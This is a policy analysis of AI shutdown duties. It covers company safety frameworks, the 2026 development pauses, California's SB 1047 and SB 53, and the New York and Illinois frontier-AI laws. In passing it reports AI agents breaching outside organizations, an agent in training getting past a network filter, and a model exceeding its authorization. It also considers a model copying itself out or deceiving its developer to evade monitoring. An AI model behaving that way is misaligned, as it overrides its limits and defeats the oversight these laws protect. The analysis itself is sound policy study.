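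The table is also too generous as a description of late 2026. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the six companies in the top row, had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. Meta's earlier framework said the company would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Its April 2026 framework lets the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decide whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed in Seoul, still had no framework two years later.

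OpenAI's change is more limited. Since April 2025, its framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards in light of the risks that other companies' models already pose. It must publicly acknowledge any adjustment, must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must keep its safeguards more protective than those of the other companies. If a competitor released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could therefore lower its own a long way and still meet the last condition. The main constraint would then be the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI would assess itself.

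### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

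The revised policy separates what Anthropic says it will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. The company may also justify going ahead partly on the basis of "marginal risk", the danger its model adds to what other companies' models already create. If this comparison plays a major role in a decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must all approve.

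The reason for the change is competition. If Anthropic stopped and its competitors did not, the world would still get equally capable models a few months later, perhaps from companies with weaker safeguards. Anthropic would also lose revenue and influence over the rules for everyone else. This argument is strongest when several competitors are about equally advanced. It is weaker when a model has a dangerous capability that no other model has, because a pause would delay the danger.

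The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute reviewed version 3.2, from April. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel worried mainly that each company now justifies weaker safeguards by pointing to the others. If every developer will relax its safeguards when a competitor does, one careless company can lower the standard for the whole industry. The panel recommended that Anthropic reverse the change, but still gave Anthropic's framework a B-minus, the highest grade of the nine it assessed.

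It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. The promise contains no exception for competition, and a model that could help to kill thousands of people is no less dangerous because a competitor sells a similar one. But the signatories may define their thresholds using "deployment contexts" and "other relevant risk factors", so a company could decide that a model's risk is intolerable only when it adds to the risk from models already available. Anthropic also announced the change and published its new policy. It has therefore probably complied with the wording of the commitments, but the assurance that governments advertised in 2024 has largely gone. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as current in mid-November 2026.

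### The pauses of 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that this support depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms verifiable by all. No company offered to pause first. Within weeks, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their work without waiting for others.

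Only one of these halts clearly followed from a written threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the higher of two levels in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had reached that level, as one would want from a company that takes its threshold seriously.

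OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, but began giving selected customers access two days later. The publicly released version refuses advanced cyber requests. Releasing the model with safeguards is consistent with the Seoul commitments, under which a risk is intolerable only if the company has not adequately mitigated it. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, tested the model and decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

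The other halts look discretionary. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, after some of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

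Anthropic made a similar decision. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyber offense, but the separate framework it wrote to comply with new laws does.

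OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference in which those models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead connected the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, and it did not need anyone else's agreement to do so.

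A few days later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had also delayed a model, from its Muse series, over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

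OpenAI could perhaps have justified shelving GPT-6.1 Astra under its framework, which requires safeguards for highly capable models, including protection against a model that acts against its developer's intentions. But the reported reason was the model's behavior, whereas the framework's thresholds measure capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Most of the other 2026 halts also followed incidents, and someone reading only the published thresholds would not have predicted them.

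These pauses are still good evidence that a large developer can stop important work at short notice, even when stopping is expensive. They are much weaker evidence that a developer will stop when it disagrees with others about the danger, because in each case the company had already decided that it had a problem. The company also decides when a voluntary pause ends. OpenAI could release GPT-6.1 Astra as soon as its leaders were satisfied with it, and the Seoul commitments would not entitle any government to see the test results first.

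## What California's SB 1047 would have required, 2024

The Seoul commitments let each company decide when to stop. In the same year, California's legislature tried to make part of those commitments a legal duty. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it never took effect. The bill is still worth studying because it defined a shutdown, which the AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 does not, and because legislators rewrote that definition three times in response to objections that any similar bill will meet.

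### Which models and copies the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". These were models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that the developer reasonably estimated to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A model had to meet both tests, whereas the two House bills of 2026 each start from one of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, described such models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

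From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar amount, which would have risen only with inflation. Regulators therefore could not have extended the bill to cheap models, even if one turned out to be dangerous.

A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. Smaller changes would have produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered without fine-tuning, for example by removing the safeguards.

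It also included copies with a limited amount of fine-tuning, but the final text seems to contain a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Suppose computing power costs $1 for every 10^18 operations, the price at which 10^26 operations cost $100 million. A $40 million fine-tune is then a new covered model and a $20 million one is a derivative, but a $5 million one is neither. If prices fell to a third of that, no fine-tuned copy would count as a derivative, because any fine-tune costing over $10 million would also use more than 3×10^25 operations.

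The June version had no minimum cost for derivatives, so it covered even cheap fine-tunes. Legislators probably added the $10 million figure to spare small companies from becoming developers, but then repeated it in a place where it had the opposite effect. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the later text, does not mention this problem and describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model.

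### What "full shutdown" meant

The final text defined a full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model that a developer controls, and all covered model derivatives that a developer controls.

The definition covered both training and operation, so a full shutdown by Heron's developer would have stopped work on Heron 2 even if nobody outside the company had ever used it. It would also have stopped reinforcement learning, which mixes training with inference.

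The second element covered operation of the model for any purpose. Closing customers' accounts would not have been enough if the developer's own engineers kept using Heron as an agent. A full shutdown would still have been reversible, because the developer could have kept the weights. A file that nobody is running is not in operation.

The third element also covered unmodified copies, which the bill counted as derivatives. A company that serves millions of people runs its model on many machines at once, and it would have had to stop each of those copies, along with the modified versions it kept for particular customers.

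The bill did not define "controlled". A developer clearly controls a model on its own servers and not one on a stranger's laptop, but it is less clear whether it controls a copy that another company runs under license. The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, but did not define "promptly". The term would surely have allowed minutes but not weeks.

### The duties on developers

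A developer would have had to have this capability before it began to train a covered model. This was sensible, because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. The OpenAI agent that got past a network filter in September 2026 did so during a training run. But read literally, this deadline would have exempted any model whose training had finished before the law took effect.

From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year to assess its compliance, and a senior executive to sign an annual statement describing how the company had checked its compliance. The bill did not tell developers how to build a shutdown capability or require them to rehearse a shutdown.

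The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol describing "in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". It would have chosen those conditions itself, much as the Seoul signatories chose their thresholds, but SB 1047 would have required it to implement the protocol as written. If Heron's protocol called for a shutdown whenever testers got past the biological safeguards and the developer had no repair ready, the developer would have broken the law by keeping Heron running in that situation.

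A company might have responded by writing shutdown conditions so narrow that they would never apply. The bill discouraged this by requiring the developer to publish its protocol with limited redactions and give the Attorney General the full version on request. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could also compare its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A protocol with no realistic shutdown conditions would have compared poorly with a stricter one, but the comparison would not have helped much if the whole industry wrote weak conditions.

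A developer could also have changed its protocol, but it would have had to publish any material change within 30 days of making it. The public might therefore have learned of a weaker shutdown condition only after the developer had relied on it. The general duty of reasonable care would still have applied.

When carrying out a full shutdown, the developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", whether stopping the model or particular derivatives could disrupt critical infrastructure. Suppose a power company used a version of Heron to balance its grid. Heron's developer might have warned the company and given it an hour to switch to manual control. It is less clear that the developer could have left that version running for a month, because the definition of a full shutdown required all the derivatives under the developer's control to stop. The clause probably would have allowed the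 developer to choose the order and timing, and perhaps to prefer a partial shutdown if its protocol permitted one, but the developer would still have needed to be able to stop everything.

The developer's duties also would not have applied to a product or service to the extent that they strictly conflicted with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If the Pentagon had bought Heron on terms that forbade any means of interrupting the service, the contract would have overridden the conflicting duties for that service, but the bill would still have applied to Heron everywhere else.

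### The separate duty on computing clusters

Developers often train on hardware that belongs to somebody else, so the bill also imposed a separate duty on the owners of large computing clusters. A cluster qualified if its machines were linked by very fast connections and it could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that minimum speed would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

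When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources being used "to train or operate models under the customer's control". The June version of the bill applied this shutdown duty only to resources used to train a covered model. The August version also applied it to resources used to run models, whether or not those were covered models.

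The bill did not specify a period over which to measure the customer's use. A customer can perform 10^26 operations on a fairly modest part of a cluster given enough time, so an operator might have had to add up many months of rentals.

In an August 2024 coalition letter, CCIA (2024), a technology industry association, argued that the identity checks and the "kill switch" would violate customers' privacy and security and drive them away from US cloud companies. The privacy complaint has some merit, since operators would have had to keep payment details and internet addresses. It is a weaker argument against the shutdown duty, because a cloud company can normally already cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The letter also quoted a requirement to assess whether customers intended to "deploy" a covered model, but the final text required operators to assess only whether customers intended to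 train one.

A more serious weakness is that the operator had to be able to cut off a customer but had no duty to do so. An operator that learned of a dangerous model on its machines and did nothing would have complied with this part of the bill.

### Who could have enforced a shutdown

No California official could have ordered a shutdown under SB 1047. The Government Operations Agency could have set computing thresholds, written binding rules for audits and issued guidance. The Attorney General could have sued, and a judge would have decided the case.

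Developers would have had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Employees could also have gone to the Attorney General if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and the bill would have barred developers from punishing them for it.

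"Critical harm" meant, roughly, mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from criminal conduct by a model with little human supervision; or comparably grave harm. The bill would have barred a developer from using a covered model or making it available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The ban exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so it would not necessarily have stopped work on Heron 2.

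This prohibition and the duty to follow the protocol would have given California a clearer legal claim against the developer than the federal government has in the Friday-night case. In that case, the developer may not have broken any law by selling access to somebody who attacks water systems, so a judge has little basis for an injunction. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have argued that keeping Heron available was illegal because it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General would have had to show that the danger was grave enough and that the attack threatened water supplies on which California depends, because the bill defined critical infrastructure by its effects in the state. The developer could still have contested the evidence, but the judge would have had clear authority to stop it.

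The bill allowed a court to grant "injunctive or declaratory relief" for a violation, and any other relief it considered appropriate, so a court could probably have ordered a full shutdown. The timing would have depended on ordinary court procedure, and the bill set no end date for such an order.

Fines against developers would have been harder to obtain, because they would have applied only from 2026 and only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. If that computing power had cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. A developer that never built a shutdown capability would have owed nothing until that failure caused such harm or an imminent threat,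 although the Attorney General could have asked a court to make it build one. A cluster operator could have owed $50,000 for a first violation even if nobody was harmed.

### The open-weight objection and the changes to the bill

The original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a full shutdown much more broadly, covering a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer or storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The Senate Judiciary Committee called the developer's duty a "kill switch" in its analysis for an April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

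The words "a person" in the definition could mean only the developer, which would limit the duty to machines the developer owned or rented, or anyone with a computer, which would extend it to every copy in the world. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, so under the broad reading it could never have met the duty, and the bill would in effect have banned the release of open weights for covered models. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, supporters of open-source models worried that only closed models could comply.

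Wiener first tried to address this in his amendments of 5 June, which limited the definition to machines held by the original developer or a cluster operator. The amendments also excluded models obtained under a license that the owner neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor negotiated separately. A typical open-weight license fits this description, since anyone can accept it by downloading the file. The standard terms that subscribers to a hosted model click through come close to fitting it too, so a developer might have argued that most of its customers' access fell outside the definition.

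The same amendments tried to settle who was responsible for a modified model. A fine-tune that used more than 25 percent of the original model's training computation no longer counted as a derivative. The later text replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3×10^25 operations, which makes a large difference for very large models. If Heron took 10^27 operations to train, the percentage rule would have left its developer responsible for a fine-tune of 2×10^26 operations. The fixed figure would have made the company that did the fine-tuning responsible.

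Two weeks later, the Assembly committee proposed a new definition that replaced the exception for licenses with the words "controlled by a developer", but applied them only to derivatives. The committee told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", because the models it downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. This was probably correct even under that wording, since a downloaded copy was a derivative controlled by its user rather than a developer. But the definition still listed "a covered model" without mentioning control, so a cautious lawyer would have wanted more assurance.

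The June definition was also flawed because it described a full shutdown as stopping "any of" the three elements. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a body that tracks media law, summarized it as stopping the training, the model or the derivatives. A developer could have stopped one training run, left the finished model online and claimed to have carried out a full shutdown. The final text changed "any" to "all" and, for the model itself, covered only models "controlled by a developer".

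The February version of the bill let a developer avoid the shutdown requirement by certifying that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a dangerous capability. Critics thought nobody could exclude that possibility, and in June the standard became "reasonable assurance". The committee then removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have needed a shutdown capability, however safe it believed the model to be. The clause about critical infrastructure, added later in the summer, addresses the concern that a sudden shutdown can itself do harm.

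The February bill had also expressly allowed courts to order a full shutdown. They could grant an injunction or order the deletion of a model's weights too, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The June text added that, for violations before 2026, a court could not order deletion and could order a full shutdown only if the model presented an imminent threat. The final text replaced the express powers and all these restrictions with the general wording on injunctions. That wording allowed a judge to grant an injunction for any violation, without waiting for harm or an imminent threat. But a company facing a deletion order would have pointed out that the legislature had removed the express reference to deletion.

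The February bill would have created a state office to advise the Governor on when an AI incident might justify a state of emergency and what he could then order. This was the closest the bill came to an official shutdown power, although the office would only have given advice. The final text included neither the office nor the guidance. Crouse (2024) reported in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* that some of the August amendments came from Anthropic.

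### What "controlled by" left uncovered

The final wording is a good reply to the open-weight objection. The *Section-By-Section Summary* explains that a developer does not control other people's copies of released weights, so it does not have to be able to shut them down. A company could have published Heron and still complied with the bill if it could shut down its own copies.

SB 1047's shutdown duty would have been weakest for dangerous models that people could download, which are the hardest to stop. If someone discovered a year after release that such a model could help to design a pathogen, the developer could have shut down its own service, but thousands of downloaded copies could have continued to run, and the bill would not have required anyone to stop them.

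Supporters of the bill could answer that it dealt with open weights before release. The developer would have had to assess the model, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from both the model and its derivatives, and keep the weights private if the risk was unreasonable. That is the right time to assess the risk, since nobody can undo a release. But the assessment depends on the developer's tests, and users may later improve the model in ways nobody anticipated. If that happened, a developer that had taken reasonable care would still have complied with the bill.

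The wording on full shutdown also excluded copies that the developer never meant to release. If someone stole Heron's weights, the thief would control that copy. If Heron copied itself to an outside server during a loss of control, the developer would not control that copy either, and arguably nobody would. The bill would still have required the developer to maintain security against both theft and escape from the start, and to report either as a safety incident within 72 hours.

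The duty on computing clusters could have helped here, because an operator with a stolen copy on its machines might have been able to shut it down even though the developer couldn't. But the operator would have needed the ability to do this only for customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a stolen copy takes far less, so a thief could easily have stayed below that level.

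### A worked example with four copies of Heron

Suppose the Governor had signed the bill and Heron's developer had then trained Heron with enough computing power to make it a covered model. One copy runs on the developer's servers. A cloud partner runs a second under license and sells access to it. Thousands of people have downloaded the weights. A bank has paid $2 million to have Heron fine-tuned on its own records, and the resulting model also runs on the developer's servers.

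New tests now show that Heron can help an amateur to make a pathogen. Heron's protocol calls for a full shutdown in this situation.

| Copy | Must the developer be able to stop it? | Who would actually stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Yes | The developer, or a court by an order against it |
| At the cloud partner | Only if the developer controls it | The developer, if its contract allows; otherwise the partner by choice |
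| Downloaded | No | Each user by choice, or a cluster operator in some cases |
| The bank's $2 million fine-tune | Probably | The developer, or a court by an order against it |

The bill would have required the developer to follow its protocol, so the developer would have had to stop the copy on its own servers without waiting for an order. It would also have had to stop training any covered successor, such as Heron 2. If it refused, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction.

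How much control the developer has over the partner's copy depends on the contract. The developer has a good deal of control if it can revoke the license at any time and the partner's systems then stop serving Heron, but very little if the partner has paid for the right to run Heron for five years without interference. The February bill expressly included machines "remotely provided by agreement", which would have made at least some of these arrangements clearer, but the final text dropped those words.

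The duty on computing clusters would not have filled this gap, because it covered models under a customer's control and the partner controls its own copy of Heron. The partner did not train Heron, so it would not have had a developer's duties either. It might have stopped serving Heron to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit, but SB 1047 would not have required it to. If the developer had instead rented the partner's machines and run Heron on them itself, the developer would have been the customer, and the partner would have needed the ability to cut the developer off.

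People who had downloaded Heron could have kept using it, and those running it on a few machines at home would not have been affected. A user who rented a very large amount of computing power might have lost access if the cluster's operator decided to act.

The apparent drafting mistake matters for the bank's version. The fine-tuning cost only $2 million, so on a literal reading the result is not a fine-tuned derivative, and the developer could claim that it does not have to be able to stop the bank's version. I would be surprised if a court accepted this, since an unmodified copy in the same data center would have to stop.

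The bank's version probably also runs together with other software, which would make it a derivative under a different part of the definition. Courts would also have had to interpret the bill liberally, in line with its purposes. A careful developer would have made sure it could stop the bank's version too.

The bank would have had no duties, because a company that spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning is not a developer under the bill. If the bank had downloaded Heron and done the same $2 million of fine-tuning on its own machines, only the bank, and not the developer, could have turned off the result. The Attorney General could not have sued the bank for running it, since the bank would not have violated the bill.

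## The veto of SB 1047 and the state laws that followed, 2024 to 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models never became law. The state has since passed a narrower law, SB 53, which New York and Illinois have largely copied. All three laws require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but none requires developers to be able to shut down a model.

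### The campaign and the veto

In a press release from Senator Wiener, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" and said that catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly". If Calvin is right, the shutdown duty was one of the more useful parts of the bill, because a company that waits until an emergency to work out how to stop its model may take too long. Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, also condemned the veto and later sponsored SB 53.

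*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported strong resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, and described the bill as imposing a form of liability on developers. The trade association CCIA and supporters of open-weight models had objected specifically to the shutdown duty, but the August amendments had largely answered the open-weight objection before the bill reached the Governor.

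Some opponents also said that there was no problem to solve, or that a state should not regulate national security. Newsom (2024) rejected both arguments in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection was that a model's cost and the computing power behind it are poor measures of its danger. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model, for example whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. His veto message does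 not mention the shutdown duty.

### Does the argument about size work against a shutdown duty?

Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger. A specialized biology model that cost a few million dollars to train might be more helpful than a general chatbot to someone making a pathogen, and SB 1047 would not have required its developer to be able to shut it down. But that is a reason to extend the shutdown requirement to more models, not to exempt the developers of the largest ones.

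Size is also a better guide to whether a shutdown duty would work than to whether a model is dangerous. Very large models usually run in data centers where someone can turn them off, but a duty on the developer can't stop downloaded copies of a small model. The developer of a small hosted model can probably already stop it by turning off a few servers. A shutdown duty therefore makes the most difference for large hosted models, which are the ones SB 1047 covered.

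The point about how people use a model applies poorly to a shutdown duty. A general-purpose model with the same weights can draft emails all day and help someone attack a water system that night. Use matters in deciding when to stop a model, but SB 1047's clause on critical infrastructure already addressed this, at least in part.

Newsom's demand for better evidence is a stronger objection to banning a model's release than to requiring that its developer be able to shut it down. Banning a harmless model deprives everyone of its use, whereas building a shutdown mechanism that is never needed mostly wastes some engineering time. Attackers might try to trigger the mechanism, and staff might trigger it by mistake, but it would still do much less harm than a mistaken ban.

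Newsom's phrase "false sense of security" applies to the shutdown duty, but for a reason he did not give. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) correctly reported that the bill covered models that companies "directly control". Anyone who missed those two words would have thought that California could turn off any dangerous model, but downloaded and stolen copies would have kept running.

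### The expert report of June 2025

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state. They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group, which published its final report in June 2025.

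The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes the recommendations in detail. The experts wanted developers to disclose their models' risks and what they were doing about them. They drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. They also recommended mandatory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users, whistleblower protection and outside assessments. None of the recommendations the committee describes concerns stopping a model.

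The experts only partly agreed with Newsom about size. They thought that no single threshold was adequate and that lawmakers should be able to change both the measure and the number. But they thought training compute might still be the most attractive cost-based measure and could work well as a cheap first filter for finding companies that deserve closer attention.

This approach makes sense if the main problem is that governments know too little, because officials who learn more about the risks can write better rules later. It does not help officials who already know that a model is dangerous and need to stop it immediately.

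### SB 53 and the missing shutdown clause

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put much of the report into law. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it.

In July 2025 Wiener agreed to an amendment that brought back the old shutdown duty in a much weaker form. It would have required a developer's published protocol to state whether the company could promptly shut down the copies it owned and controlled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that developers would only have to disclose whether they had this ability, not to have it. Heron's developer could have answered "no" and still complied. But few companies would want to publish that answer, so the disclosure requirement alone might have led some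 of them to build the capability.

The bill no longer contained the clause when Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also omits two other parts of the July amendments: a duty for the company to state what it would do when a model reached each danger threshold, and annual outside audits from 2030.

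SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. So Newsom accepted a law that still selects models by computing power and companies by size. The legislature conceded in the law's findings that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require further legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year but cannot change them.

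A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to describe ten things, including how the company sets danger thresholds, reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and responds to critical safety incidents. The incident response item is the closest the law comes to requiring a shutdown, but a company could satisfy it by describing a process that doesn't include shutting down the model. No provision requires a developer to be able to stop a model or lets an official order it to stop one.

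### Catastrophic risk and the reporting deadlines

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
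- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

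The definition includes the words "no meaningful human oversight," so the Friday-night attack could fit it if the attacker sends Heron off as an agent to find its own way in. The attack probably does not fit if the attacker directs each step, even though the water is just as unsafe.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office reviews the reports and may pass them to the Governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law gives it no power over the model.

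All but one of these incidents involve harm that has already happened. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a thief copied Heron's weights and nobody had yet been harmed, SB 53 would not require a report, whereas SB 1047 could have required one within 72 hours.

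### New York removes its ban on dangerous deployments

New York came closer to giving the state power to stop a model. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model conduct. Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025), a law firm, noted that the Attorney General could have sought an injunction as well as fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state could therefore have asked a judge to take a dangerous model offline without first finding that the company had broken a promise in its own documents.

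Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law much closer to California's. City & State New York (2025) described her proposed changes as a complete rewrite and reported that the two sides at first seemed to be at a stalemate. Legislative leaders then won some stronger terms, and she signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that they would amend it in the new year.

She signed the amended version, which does not contain the deployment ban, on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final act also drops the annual audits and the special protection for whistleblowers, and takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious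 injury, they will have 24 hours.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not whether its models are safe. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The new office that enforces this, within the Department of Financial Services, can also write rules, but the bill's examples concern reporting and publication, not shutdowns.

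### Illinois adds audits

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, so its support for SB 315 suggests that large developers find published frameworks and incident reports much easier to accept than the earlier bill's duties.

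The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and New York's deadlines of 72 and 24 hours. Its filing requirement, which starts in 2027, also resembles New York's. Its main addition is a requirement that large developers undergo an annual independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such mandate in the country. The audits and the duty to publish a framework both begin in 2028.

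The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, and must assess its internal controls. If Heron promises in its framework that engineers can stop every hosted copy within ten minutes, an auditor could ask for proof, but if the framework doesn't mention shutdown, the auditor has no such promise to check.

### If the developer keeps a dangerous model running

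The three laws give state attorneys general much weaker tools than SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act would have done.

| Measure | Status | Bans deployment at unreasonable risk? | What the attorney general can seek under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | Yes | An injunction, and fines in some cases |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Rewritten in 2026 | Yes | An injunction, and fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million |
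| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Final RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, with the framework duty from 2028 | No | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

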